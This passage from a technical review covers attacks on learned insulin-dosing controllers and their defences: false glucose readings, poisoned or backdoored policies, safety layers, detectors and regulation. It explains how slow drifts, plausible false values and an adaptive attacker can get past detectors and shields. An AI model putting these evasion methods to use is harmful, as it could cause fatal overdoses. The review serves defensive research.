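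Niu and Lam point out that a fixed model becomes less reliable as a patient's body and habits change, and they regard continuous learning that doesn't erase earlier knowledge as an unsolved problem. Updating the detector regularly could help, but if an attacker raised the readings gradually over weeks, the updated detector might treat the false values as normal for that patient.

### Testing without real attacks

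All these detectors learned from faults, simulated attacks or normal records, because there are no public recordings of a real attack on an insulin system. Such recordings are also lacking for medical monitoring in general, according to *DSTAN-Med* (Hasan, Islam and Hossain, 2026), because a real attack is a crime that must be reported to the authorities and a test attack on equipment in use would endanger patients.

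Researchers added false values to hospital records from bedside monitors, which measured heart rate, oxygen, blood pressure, breathing and temperature. The false data included sudden spikes, frozen values, slow drifts and constant offsets. Their detector caught 84.3% of the attacks when these types were mixed, and 91.2% of its alarms were correct. These results are weak evidence of how well it would detect false glucose readings, because a bedside monitor has several signals that normally change together, so a false value in one can conflict with the rest. An artificial pancreas usually has only one glucose sensor and a record of insulin doses.

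The filter that the design uses to reduce false alarms would also be risky in an insulin loop. It cancels an alarm if every reading is physically plausible and has not changed too quickly. In the hospital data, this improved precision by 3.8 percentage points and caused almost no additional missed attacks. But a careful attacker would choose plausible glucose values and change them slowly, and the filter would then cancel a correct alarm.

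### Finger-prick tests and second sensors

An independent measurement, such as a finger-prick test, avoids many of these problems. The test uses a different sample and a separate meter, so false data on the CGM's radio link can't affect it. It would reveal a large change to the CGM reading, but not one of a few mg/dL. A detector could ask the wearer for a test when the evidence is suspicious but not conclusive. Wearers might accept such a request every ten days, but not three times a day. The result should appear on the meter, because a compromised phone could display false values for both the meter and the CGM.

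A second glucose sensor can check the first one continuously. Because a meal raises both readings while an attack on one sensor raises only that sensor's reading, the detector doesn't need meal data or a prediction of insulin's effect. If each sensor has independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 14 mg/dL, and a 1% false-alarm rate would require an alarm threshold of about 36 mg/dL. Averaging the difference over an hour could reveal smaller biases, but not if the two sensors always differ slightly because of their calibration or position on the body.

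Two sensors of the same model may share a security weakness, and malware on a phone that receives readings from both could change them together. If the readings disagree, the system can't tell which sensor is wrong without more evidence, and it still has to decide what dose to give. A third sensor could show which one is wrong, but few people would want to wear three.

Other body signals might offer a more independent check. Niu and Lam describe work by Panda and colleagues, who used a wearable heart monitor to look for glucose readings that didn't match the timing of the heartbeat. An attacker would then have to falsify two very different signals consistently. However, the link between heart rhythm and glucose varies with the patient's condition, so like the glucose models, this method has difficulty with individual differences.

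## Limiting and correcting doses before delivery

If false readings or a poisoned policy lead to a dangerous dose, a separate component can still stop that dose before the pump delivers it. This component is the safety layer, which some papers call a shield. The policy proposes a dose, the layer checks it against a rule or a forecast, and the pump receives only a dose that passes. In the simplest version,

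delivered dose = the smaller of the proposed dose and the permitted dose

A safety layer checks the dose and, unlike a detector, does not need to recognise the manipulation behind it. It can therefore cut an overdose whether a backdoor or an ordinary software bug caused it. Its effectiveness depends on how it calculates the permitted dose, and most methods rely on the glucose readings.

### Kinds of limit

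| Limit | What the layer uses | Effect of a false high reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each dose | The proposed dose | None, but repeated doses can still add up |
| Cap on active insulin, or on the total over several hours | The record of past doses | None, if the record is correct |
| Low-glucose suspension | The current reading, often with its trend | The suspension never starts |
| Predictive check | Readings, past doses and a model of the patient | The forecast is too high, so the check permits too much |
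| Fallback to a conventional controller | Readings and past doses | The fallback also gives too much |

A cap on each dose is the easiest limit to check, and RL4BG already has one. A cap on active insulin limits how much can be working at once, so the layer has to estimate how quickly earlier doses wear off. Low-glucose suspension stops delivery when the reading falls below a threshold. A predictive check acts earlier by forecasting glucose with the proposed dose included and refusing the dose if the forecast drops too low. A fallback is a simpler controller that takes over when the policy's doses fail the check.

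Malware on a phone could disable a safety layer that runs on the same phone. *KnowSafe* suggests putting the layer inside the pump, close to the motor that delivers the insulin, where it is harder to attack.

### What a cap on total insulin adds

The wearer in the earlier example has a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, and each extra unit lowers their glucose by 40 mg/dL. RL4BG's cap allows this person 3.6 units every five minutes. If a poisoned policy orders that maximum at every step, a layer that checks each dose separately will approve them all. A second cap could limit the total in any three hours to 3 units more than a conservative controller would give. In the table, the conservative controller is assumed to order nothing during this time.

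| Doses ordered | Insulin delivered with the per-dose cap | Insulin delivered with both caps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 units | 3 units |
| 3 (15 minutes) | 10.8 units | 3 units |
| 12 (one hour) | 43.2 units | 3 units |
| 36 (three hours) | 129.6 units | 3 units |

The pump can offset 3 extra units by withholding basal insulin for three hours. Glucose would still dip, because the extra insulin starts to act before withholding basal insulin has much effect. Offsetting 43.2 units this way would take 43 hours, but all of that insulin would act within about six hours.

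To keep the same three-hour total with a smaller per-dose cap, each of the 36 five-minute doses would have to be limited to 3 ÷ 36, or about 0.083 units. That is this wearer's normal basal delivery in five minutes, so the controller could never cover a meal. The cap on total insulin still lets the policy give 3 units at once when a meal begins.

### A conservative controller as the limit

The three-hour figure comes from *GlucOS*, which describes an artificial pancreas that can run a dosing model from an untrusted source. Its designers reasoned that all correct algorithms deliver about the same amount of insulin over enough time, because food determines how much a person needs. A good learned model may give insulin earlier than a cautious controller, but it shouldn't give much more in total.

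Every five minutes, a PID controller and the learned model each calculate a delivery rate. The software adds up how much the learned model's doses have exceeded the PID controller's over the past three hours. If the excess is less than three hours of basal insulin, the pump uses the learned model's rate. Otherwise, the software cuts the dose to fit the limit. As old doses drop out of the three-hour window, a malicious model can exceed the PID controller's doses again. But while the PID controller's rate is zero, the malicious model can't deliver more than the normal basal rate on average.

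The designers tested this on 21 virtual patients. The table shows time in range when the learned model worked properly.

| Controller | Adults | Adolescents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller alone | 88.25% | 81.98% | 77.31% |
| Learned model without a limit | 93.49% | 85.23% | 86.60% |
| Learned model with the limit | 92.88% | 82.38% | 85.42% |

They then made the model malicious by multiplying its doses by ten. Without the limit, average time in range fell from 88.44% to 0%, and every patient's glucose stayed below 70 mg/dL throughout. With the limit, time in range was 78.22%.

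The PID controller alone kept glucose in range 82.48% of the time. Adding a limited learned model raised this by 4.4 points when the model was honest and lowered it by 4.3 when it was malicious, a modest loss for protection against a fatal attack. However, *GlucOS* doesn't report how much of the out-of-range time with the malicious model was below 70 mg/dL. The designers aimed for less than 4%, which they would have missed if even a fifth of that out-of-range time was low.

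The paper also reports tests of a model that gave too little insulin. Without the limit, patients spent most of their time above 180 mg/dL. The paper describes the results with the limit as similar to those for overdosing, but it doesn't give figures or say how much the model reduced the doses.

#### Checks on the pump software and the body

Another part of the system checks messages between the pump's driver software and the pump. If the driver adds, changes or drops a dose command, the system rejects further commands and hands control to the wearer. If the driver drops an order to cancel a dose, the system first sends the cancellation itself. In a test with a pump attached to a stuffed animal, the designers tampered with the driver, and the check caught every altered command. It raised no false alarms in a week of normal use by one person.

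The system also compares the observed change in glucose with the change predicted from the insulin delivered. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than predicted, the system stops delivery. If this lasts more than two hours, it alerts the wearer and switches to manual dosing. This check can respond to problems that no dose limit covers, such as insulin that enters a vein and acts too quickly.

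The designers used mathematical proofs to check the most critical software and found nine bugs. The core algorithms were correct, and the bugs were in apparently less important parts, such as the user settings. A safety layer with a correct algorithm but the wrong settings can still enforce the wrong limit.

#### Use by seven people

Seven people with type 1 diabetes used the system, but only one used it to deliver insulin. He started in November 2023, and the paper reports one week with the learned model. His time in range rose from 96.3% with the PID controller to 97.2% with the learned model, and his time below 70 mg/dL fell from 0.67% to zero. For 27.1% of the time, the pump followed the PID controller's command instead of the learned model's, so the limit often restricted an uncompromised model.

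The other six were students who used only the alerts for two months. The software warned them if their recent readings suggested low glucose within 15 minutes. Their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, although they already had ordinary sensor alerts. The human results also show that one person could tolerate the dose limit. Nobody attacked the system while people were using it, so the evidence that the limit stops an attack comes from simulation.

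### Predicting a hazard and steering away from it

*GlucOS* limits doses without predicting their effect on glucose, whereas *KnowSafe* uses a neural network to forecast glucose over the next 30 minutes and the next two hours. If the forecast leaves the range from 70 to 180 mg/dL, a planning program adapted from robotics looks for a gradual path back to the target range. Another network calculates the doses needed to follow it. The designers trained both networks with penalties for breaking medical safety rules.

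The safety layer was tested with OpenAPS and a basal-bolus controller on 20 virtual patients. Each of the 17,640 runs covered 12.5 hours overnight, without food or exercise. The simulated faults and attacks stopped insulin, changed the dose, or froze or shifted the glucose value inside the controller. The safety layer still received the true glucose readings.

Without protection, 6,545 runs became hazardous. The short-range forecast identified all of them, and the full system kept glucose in range in 92.8%, compared with 50.9% for fixed rules based on the same medical knowledge. In the runs where the full system failed, glucose rose above 180 mg/dL in 428 and fell below 70 mg/dL in 44, but never below 54 mg/dL.

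The layer also intervened in 5.4% of the runs that would have been safe, or about one night in 19, without causing a new hazard. By comparison, a single neural network that replaced suspicious doses succeeded in 85.4% of the hazardous runs, but it intervened in 96.9% of the safe ones and made 21.3% of them hazardous.

The designers also simulated an attacker who knew how the layer worked and paused the attack whenever the layer was about to trigger. Glucose never left the target range. The same kind of attacker succeeded in 5,026 runs against a simpler layer that predicted only one step ahead.

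These are strong results for overnight control, but the tests favoured the system. The designers trained it on three quarters of the runs and tested it on the rest, so it faced types of attack it had already seen in training. Unannounced meals, which RL4BG has to handle every day, would make forecasting much harder.

### Predictive shielding for new patients

Shielding studies more often test whether a policy stays safe with new patients. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, researchers used eight algorithms that penalise unsafe behaviour during training. They trained policies on one virtual patient per age group and tested them on nine others. For seven of the algorithms, time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower with the new patients.

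The researchers then added a shield that forecasts glucose for two hours after each of the policy's preferred actions. If the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield makes that action less likely. The researchers report an average gain of 6.08 percentage points in time in range for type 1 diabetes. Their results for all eight algorithms average about 4.5 points, but the six that improved average 6.06, so the published figure probably leaves out the two that got slightly worse.

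The shield did little for the weakest policy because it only adjusts the policy's scores for each action and never completely rules one out. That is a serious limitation against a poisoned policy, which might score an overdose very highly. The simulated patients also ate carbohydrate whenever the shield recommended it, but an insulin pump can't make a sleeping wearer eat.

The study compared this shield with a set of fixed rules that suspended boluses when glucose was falling below 100 mg/dL and added a correction dose when it was above 250. Glucose control was often worse with these rules than with no shield. A correction dose could push glucose too low, which triggered a rescue snack that raised it again.

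### Learned controllers with built-in checks

Some recent controllers include a safety layer from the start. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes TSODE, a controller that chooses boluses of up to 3 units. A neural network forecasts the effect of each proposed dose, and the software checks that forecast using a safety margin based on the network's earlier errors. If the dose fails the check, the software searches for the largest one that passes, or gives none. It then applies caps on active insulin and late-night doses.

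TSODE kept virtual adults in range 83.75% of the time on average, though the paper's abstract gives 87.9%. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 8.83% of the time, about two hours a day, which is more than double the limit *GlucOS* set as its goal. Liu and colleagues present this as a large improvement on PID control, which left patients low for 21.76% of the time. But PID control in Fox and colleagues' tests left patients low for only 1.98% of the time, so Liu and colleagues' PID controller was probably badly tuned. Liu and colleagues didn't test TSODE without its safety check, so the check's contribution is unknown.

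Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, tested their controller with and without its safety checks. The software simulates 30 possible sequences of doses over the next half hour, rejects the unsafe ones and chooses the best of the rest. If none is safe, a simple formula adjusts the policy's dose according to the current reading and its trend. Virtual adults spent 72.51% of the time in range with these checks and 69.97% without them. Virtual children did worse with the controller than with standard basal-bolus dosing, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to children's faster and larger glucose swings.

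The controller in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) adjusts each proposed dose according to current glucose and its trend. It reached a median time in range of 87.45% with no severe hypoglycaemia. Huang and colleagues object that this correction responds to a problem rather than preventing it. The policy receives an hour of glucose readings and no record of past doses, so it has little to check a false reading against.

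None of these three controllers was tested against an attacker. The simulations included ordinary disturbances, such as sensor error or irregular meals, and patients who differed in how they responded to insulin.

### When the safety layer receives the same false reading

*GlucOS* excludes tampered sensors from the attacks it covers, and its safeguards could fail against them. If a tampered sensor kept reporting 400 mg/dL, the PID controller would order large doses too. The limit on the learned model is measured from the PID controller's doses, so it would rise with them. The check on glucose changes wouldn't help either, because it detects glucose that falls too fast, and a stuck reading doesn't fall.

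Predictive shielding comes with a mathematical guarantee that fails in the same way. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast is never more than ε too high. If the shield permits only doses with

lowest forecast glucose ≥ 70 + ε

then true glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL with probability at least 1 − α. The study's threshold of 80 corresponds to an ε of 10. An attacker who adds 50 mg/dL to every reading could make the forecast about 50 too high. A dose that takes true glucose down to 30 mg/dL could then pass the check.

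Some safety layers could make the attack worse. The fixed rules in the shielding study require a correction bolus when the reading is above 250 mg/dL and less than 2 units of insulin are active. TSODE skips its forecast check when glucose reads high and is rising. Huang and colleagues describe their check in two ways, one of which also treats a forecast above 250 mg/dL as unsafe. Under that version, a reading stuck at 400 mg/dL would probably trigger the fallback formula, which multiplies the policy's dose by about 3.6 during the day. These rules make sense when the sensor is right, because untreated high glucose is harmful, but they give a falsely high reading more influence over the dose.

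*KnowSafe* includes one test of a partial solution, in which the software stopped using readings that a separate detector flagged as false and estimated glucose from earlier trusted data. The success rate fell from 92.8% to 88.7%, and the share of runs with glucose below 70 mg/dL rose from 0.7% to 3.5%. The system kept most of its benefit, but an undetected attack would leave the layer working with false data.

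Caps based only on past doses avoid this problem, provided the delivery record is correct. However, a dose that is right for a meal can be dangerous without one. If the wearer in the example needs 1 unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, a 60-gram meal requires 6 units. Without food, the same 6 units could lower glucose by 240 mg/dL. A cap high enough for the meal would prevent the 43-unit overdose but still allow severe hypoglycaemia.

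One compromise would be to set a low cap on automatic doses and raise it after the wearer confirms a meal or enters a finger-prick result. An attacker who controlled only the sensor could then do much less damage. But the wearer would have to confirm meals again, which RL4BG was designed to avoid.

### The harm from withholding insulin

Wrongly reducing a dose is usually safer than wrongly increasing it, but it can still do serious harm. In the same example, an eight-hour night without basal insulin would raise glucose from 120 to about 440 mg/dL and could cause ketoacidosis.

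An attacker could use the safety layer to cause this harm. False low readings would trigger suspension, and a layer that can only reduce doses couldn't restore the missing insulin. Altered commands could have a similar effect if every failed check stopped the pump. *KnowSafe* criticises earlier designs that shut the pump down under attack, because they leave the wearer without normal treatment. Failures of its own design led to high glucose almost ten times as often as low glucose, which is the safer balance.

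False alarms matter because they can stop insulin when the body needs it. Over 90 days, the check on glucose changes in *GlucOS* found a mismatch 9.0% of the time for its one full user, or roughly two hours a day. The longest episode lasted 65 minutes. In the week that the designers examined closely, exercise caused all five episodes of at least half an hour. Briefly stopping insulin is sensible during exercise, when the body needs less of it, but after a missed meal dose it could prolong high glucose. The designers concluded that suspension isn't always the right response.

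Handing control to the wearer works only if the wearer is awake and able to take over. If the system flags the readings as unreliable at night, a fixed basal rate may be a better fallback than stopping the pump. A fixed rate doesn't depend on the sensor, and it avoids both a run of large doses and hours without insulin. It would still deliver too much insulin if glucose were already low, so the system should also wake the wearer for a finger-prick test.

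## What regulators and security assessments ask for

Manufacturers choose which protections to build into an insulin system, but they need regulators' permission to sell it. US and European rules both require manufacturers to look for security risks and control them, but neither specifies how well a learned controller must withstand false readings.

### US rules before and after sale

In December 2022, Congress added Section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a device with a Bluetooth radio or a USB port counts as able to connect to the internet, so the law covers practically any sensor or pump that works in a closed loop.

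A company that wants to sell such a device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale. It must also have processes that provide reasonable assurance of security and submit a list of the device's software components. When someone discovers a flaw in a common component, these lists show which products contain it.

These duties have applied to new submissions since 29 March 2023, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. An older product comes under the law only when its manufacturer makes a change that needs FDA review. A pump that the FDA authorised in 2019 can therefore stay on sale under the earlier rules until such a change, which may give its manufacturer a reason to put off improvements.

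A manufacturer must patch less serious vulnerabilities on a regular schedule that it can justify, and must patch those that could cause uncontrolled risk as soon as possible, outside that schedule. A flaw that let a stranger command a bolus would presumably belong to the second group. The FDA also recommends tracking how long each patch takes to develop and how long it takes to reach the devices in use.

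#### What the FDA expects to see

The FDA's current guidance on these submissions, dated 3 February 2026, replaced a June 2025 version. It is not binding, and a company can meet its legal duties in another way. The guidance recommends a threat model, or analysis of possible attacks, that covers the whole system, including connected devices and update servers. It also recommends that manufacturers assume an attacker can alter, block and replay messages on hospital networks.

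The FDA uses a thermometer to show that a device's security needs depend on the whole system it is part of. A simple, unconnected thermometer needs few protections, but one in a safety-critical control loop needs many more. The same applies to a glucose sensor once a pump acts on its readings automatically.

The FDA also asks manufacturers to judge risk by how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because it believes the probability of an attack cannot be calculated from past incidents. Attacks on insulin pumps have no known victims, so a calculation from past incidents would put the risk close to zero.

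The recommended tests include feeding the software malformed or unexpected data and having specialists try to break in. The company should report how independent the testers were from the designers. The FDA can refuse authorisation if the evidence is inadequate, and gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat.

These tests could still miss the attacks on RL4BG. A false reading of 400 mg/dL looks valid, so a test with malformed data would not include it. The manufacturer would have to list plausible false readings in its threat model and test its protections against them.

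#### Guidance on machine learning

The FDA published separate draft guidance on AI in medical devices in January 2025. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the threats listed in the draft include data poisoning and model evasion, in which an attacker uses inputs designed to mislead a model. The FDA has put the final version on its lower-priority "B-List" of planned guidance. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said the centre plans to issue it.

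*FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a dramatic increase in reviewers' security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. The FDA has also recognised CR515:2025, an industry report on the security of machine-learning devices. The manufacturer of a learned insulin controller should therefore expect detailed questions, though the cybersecurity guidance does not define what counts as an adequate answer.

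### European rules and diabetes standards

In the European Union, the main law is the Medical Device Regulation, which puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class. As Niu and Lam summarise it, devices must not fail because of a security attack and must have the necessary protections. No manufacturer could guarantee that a device will withstand every attack, so in practice the duty is to reduce the risk. The guidance document MDCG 2019-16 explains how, but in more general terms than the FDA's guidance.

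The EU AI Act of 2024 is due to add requirements for learned controllers. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a medical device that needs outside assessment, or is itself such a device. Where appropriate, developers of high-risk systems must protect them against data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead the model. The Act requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for robustness, but it sets no required score. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as their starting date, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

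The US and the EU leave manufacturers to define the threat model. Niu and Lam object that this makes it hard to turn general requirements into protections for a particular device. They also criticise the lack of a formal, independent way to establish that a product can resist or recover from an attack.

The Diabetes Technology Society, a nonprofit organisation, created the DTSec standard to fill this gap. It sets security requirements for connected diabetes devices and provides for outside laboratories to check products against them, so buyers don't have to rely on the manufacturer's word. DTSec led to IEEE 2621, a family of standards for wireless diabetes devices that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022. But protecting a device's software and messages does not by itself limit the dose that a policy orders when a false reading gets through.

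### Following a false value to a dose

System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) is a method for finding how an attack on one part of a system could cause harm elsewhere. It starts from the harm and works back to the conditions that could cause it. The table applies its steps to an artificial pancreas.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Name the losses to prevent | Injury or death of the wearer |
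| Name the hazards that could cause them | Far more active insulin than the wearer needs |
| List the control actions | The controller orders a dose or tells the pump to stop |
| Find when each action is unsafe | A meal-sized dose when glucose is normal and the wearer has not eaten |
| Set constraints to prevent this | No series of large doses based on the glucose sensor alone |

An analyst then asks what could make the controller order the unsafe dose. RL4BG might do so if its input showed a steep rise in glucose. Part of that input is stored readings that a sensor sent by radio, so the analyst checks whether a false value could be inserted at the sensor, over the radio link or in the stored readings. Working backward from the dose also reveals causes that involve no attacker, such as a recalled glucose app that sometimes recorded the same reading twice.

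Mitra and colleagues applied the method to d-Nav, an FDA-authorised app that recommends insulin doses. In their scenario, an attacker alters glucose readings on their way to the learned model, which then forecasts the wrong glucose level. As a result, the dose calculator recommends too much insulin, and the wearer or a connected pump delivers it. A language model generated this scenario from a description of the system and a known weakness in compatible equipment. Nobody attacked a real device, so the scenario shows a possible route to harm but not how often an attack would succeed.

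The group also reviewed 15 medical devices that use machine learning, five of them for diabetes, and judged 11 vulnerable to false data injection. The reviewers had to guess some of the learning methods because manufacturers keep them confidential. They list d-Nav as using reinforcement learning, but a 2024 paper by Elnawawy and colleagues, which shares several authors with the review, lists two kinds of neural network instead. Outsiders evidently can't always tell whether a product uses a learned policy. Mitra and colleagues wrote that none of the automated insulin systems then on the market used machine learning.

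Public documents contain little evidence of thorough security work. Mitra and colleagues inspected FDA summaries of machine-learning devices and, for more than 65% of the devices, found either no information about the manufacturer's security assessment or an inadequate method. The figure was above 80% in the 2024 paper, and newer summaries mention security more often. Manufacturers may do assessments without describing them publicly, so the true share of devices without an adequate assessment is probably lower.

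#### Automating the search

Working through every component by hand is slow. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates much of the work. It uses a device's documents to identify its technologies, such as the operating system and radio protocol, and looks up the ten most recent known flaws for each. A language model then picks out the flaws that could let someone insert false data and writes a scenario describing how each could lead to patient harm.

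The researchers ran the tool on documents for five FDA-cleared devices. They checked the selected flaws by hand and used two other language models to evaluate the scenarios for the flaws they confirmed.

| Device | Purpose | Flaws selected | Flaws confirmed | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Insulin dose advice | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| ABMD | Bone density | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| IDx-DR | Diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 | 13 |
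| KIDScore D3 | Embryo assessment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Pulse and breathing | 17 | 8 | 8 |

Hallajiyan and colleagues report 95.3% accuracy for the scenarios, but this is the average of the five devices' percentages. Counting each scenario equally gives 32 out of 36, or 89%. For d-Nav, more than half of the selected flaws were irrelevant, so an analyst still has to check the list.

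The tool may also miss some flaws. It rejected 108 of the 165 it found, and the researchers checked 22 of the rejections without finding a mistake. If five of the 108 had been relevant, a random sample of 22 would still have missed all five about 31% of the time. A flaw outside the ten most recent would never reach this stage, even if nobody had patched it.

The main benefit is speed. The researchers estimate that analysing IDx-DR by hand would take five and a half hours, compared with about three minutes for the tool. A manufacturer could repeat the search whenever a new flaw became public. But the tool doesn't run the learned model, so measuring how much a false reading would change the dose requires a simulation like the one Chang and colleagues ran on RL4BG.

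### Why separate component tests are not enough

Suppose one company makes a sensor, another a dosing policy and a third a pump. Each product can pass its own tests because the sensor is accurate in normal use, the policy controls glucose well with genuine readings, and the pump delivers exactly the doses the policy orders. If someone then falsifies the sensor reading so that it stays at 400 mg/dL, the policy may order repeated large doses, and the pump will deliver them.

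Testing components separately can also make a flaw look less serious than it is. Elnawawy and colleagues give the example of a glucose meter whose readings an attacker can change and a phone whose data an attacker can read but not change. The phone's flaw seems minor on its own, but its data on meals and past doses can help an attacker choose false glucose readings that the model will accept.

A learned model makes this harder to judge because an assessor can't tell from the size of an error how it will affect the dose. An assessor with only the sensor's test results would dismiss a 1 mg/dL error, even though changes that small may be harmful under RL4BG.

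Several common assessment methods have this weakness, according to Elnawawy and colleagues. Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) covers how individual parts fail, but doesn't trace a security flaw through to the model's output. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws, but may give a loss of service the same score in an insulin system as in a web application. Elnawawy and colleagues also criticise the FDA's 2014 guidance for concentrating on connections to computer networks. The current guidance covers the whole system.

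Insulin systems increasingly combine parts from different companies. The FDA has created categories for pumps, sensors and dosing algorithms that can work with other manufacturers' products, and Mitra and colleagues list five insulin systems that use such components. An algorithm that supported nine sensors, five phones and four pumps would have 180 possible combinations. Testing each device once on its own would take 18 assessments and leave all the combinations untested.

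### What the rules leave open for learned controllers

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance doesn't specify a standard set of false readings and commands for testing a learned controller, a way to measure the resulting harm, or how much harm is acceptable. The European rules don't appear to specify these either. Two manufacturers could therefore both report that they had tested for false data injection, even if one had tried random errors and the other had searched for the most harmful sequence.

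The research has the same problem. Chang and colleagues counted hypoglycaemic failures, *GlucOS* reports time in range, and *KnowSafe* counts runs in which glucose left the target range. Nobody can rank the three systems from these figures. A common measure could be

added harm = share of runs with severe low glucose under attack − share without an attack

with a matching measure for high glucose.

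Much of what such a test needs already exists. Every manufacturer could run the same attacks on the virtual patients in the UVA/Padova simulator. The FDA already sets numerical accuracy requirements for glucose sensors that work with other companies' products, so requiring a certain level of performance would not be new for these devices.

A minimum test with published results seems better than letting each company choose its own test, provided nobody treats a pass as proof of safety. The best argument against a fixed test is that manufacturers would design controllers to pass it. A controller could pass by recognising the listed attacks and still fail against a slightly different one. Regulators could reduce this problem by keeping some attacks secret and searching for the worst case. A pass mark would also be hard to set, because a controller can reduce the risk of low glucose under attack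 by keeping glucose higher every day.

### Cost, updates and access

Security assessment takes specialists' time, which would burden small companies most. Hogan Lovells reports that the depth of the FDA's questions surprises some companies, even when a product's only connection is a USB port. Mitra and colleagues say that manufacturers may not want to spend time answering an outside analyst's questions or to disclose confidential methods. A shared simulator test would be cheap to run, but hardware tests on every combination of sensor, phone and pump would not. It would make sense to test the dosing algorithm in simulation first and reserve hardware tests for the most worrying results.

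#### Changing an approved algorithm

Requiring full approval for every update could leave wearers with a known fault for longer. To avoid unnecessary work, the FDA asks for less security documentation when a change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as an algorithm change that doesn't alter the software's structure or connections.

Retraining a policy could fit that description. The new network could keep the same inputs, outputs and connections but react much more sharply to small errors, or contain a backdoor. The example therefore puts retraining a learned controller in the wrong category, although the FDA still reviews the device's safety and considers known security concerns.

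A manufacturer can make changes faster under a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes in advance and the performance they must achieve. If a change to an approved device follows the plan and the device stays safe and effective, the manufacturer doesn't need to file another application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A plan for a learned controller could require every retrained version to pass the same manipulation test before release. Urgent fixes to a radio link could go ahead without waiting for a retrained controller.

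#### Open-source systems

Stronger protection can also lock out wearers who want to use their own data or choose their own dosing algorithm. Niu and Lam explain that people build open-source systems partly to get better control without waiting for official approval, but object that these systems lack the rigorous testing of regulated devices and have no responsible party to help if something goes wrong. Section 524B places its duties on whoever submits a device to the FDA, so it does not require volunteers who only publish code to supply patches.

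Public code has advantages too, because anyone can inspect it and developers can test it carefully, as the comparison of two versions of Trio showed. Locking every device could also push some wearers back to old, insecure pumps.

In its guidance, the FDA says manufacturers should not use security controls to keep users from their device data. That supports access to glucose readings and dose records, but it doesn't give wearers a right to send commands from software of their choice. The difference matters because someone who can only read the data can't change a dose directly.

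A pump can authenticate commands and still work with open-source controllers. It could let its wearer approve a particular controller through a deliberate physical step, then reject commands from every other device. This would protect the wearer from strangers but not from faults in the chosen software, so the pump would still need its own dose limits. Regulators can also authorise software with open-source origins. Tidepool adapted the open-source Loop algorithm, and the FDA has authorised an insulin system called twiist that uses Tidepool's version.
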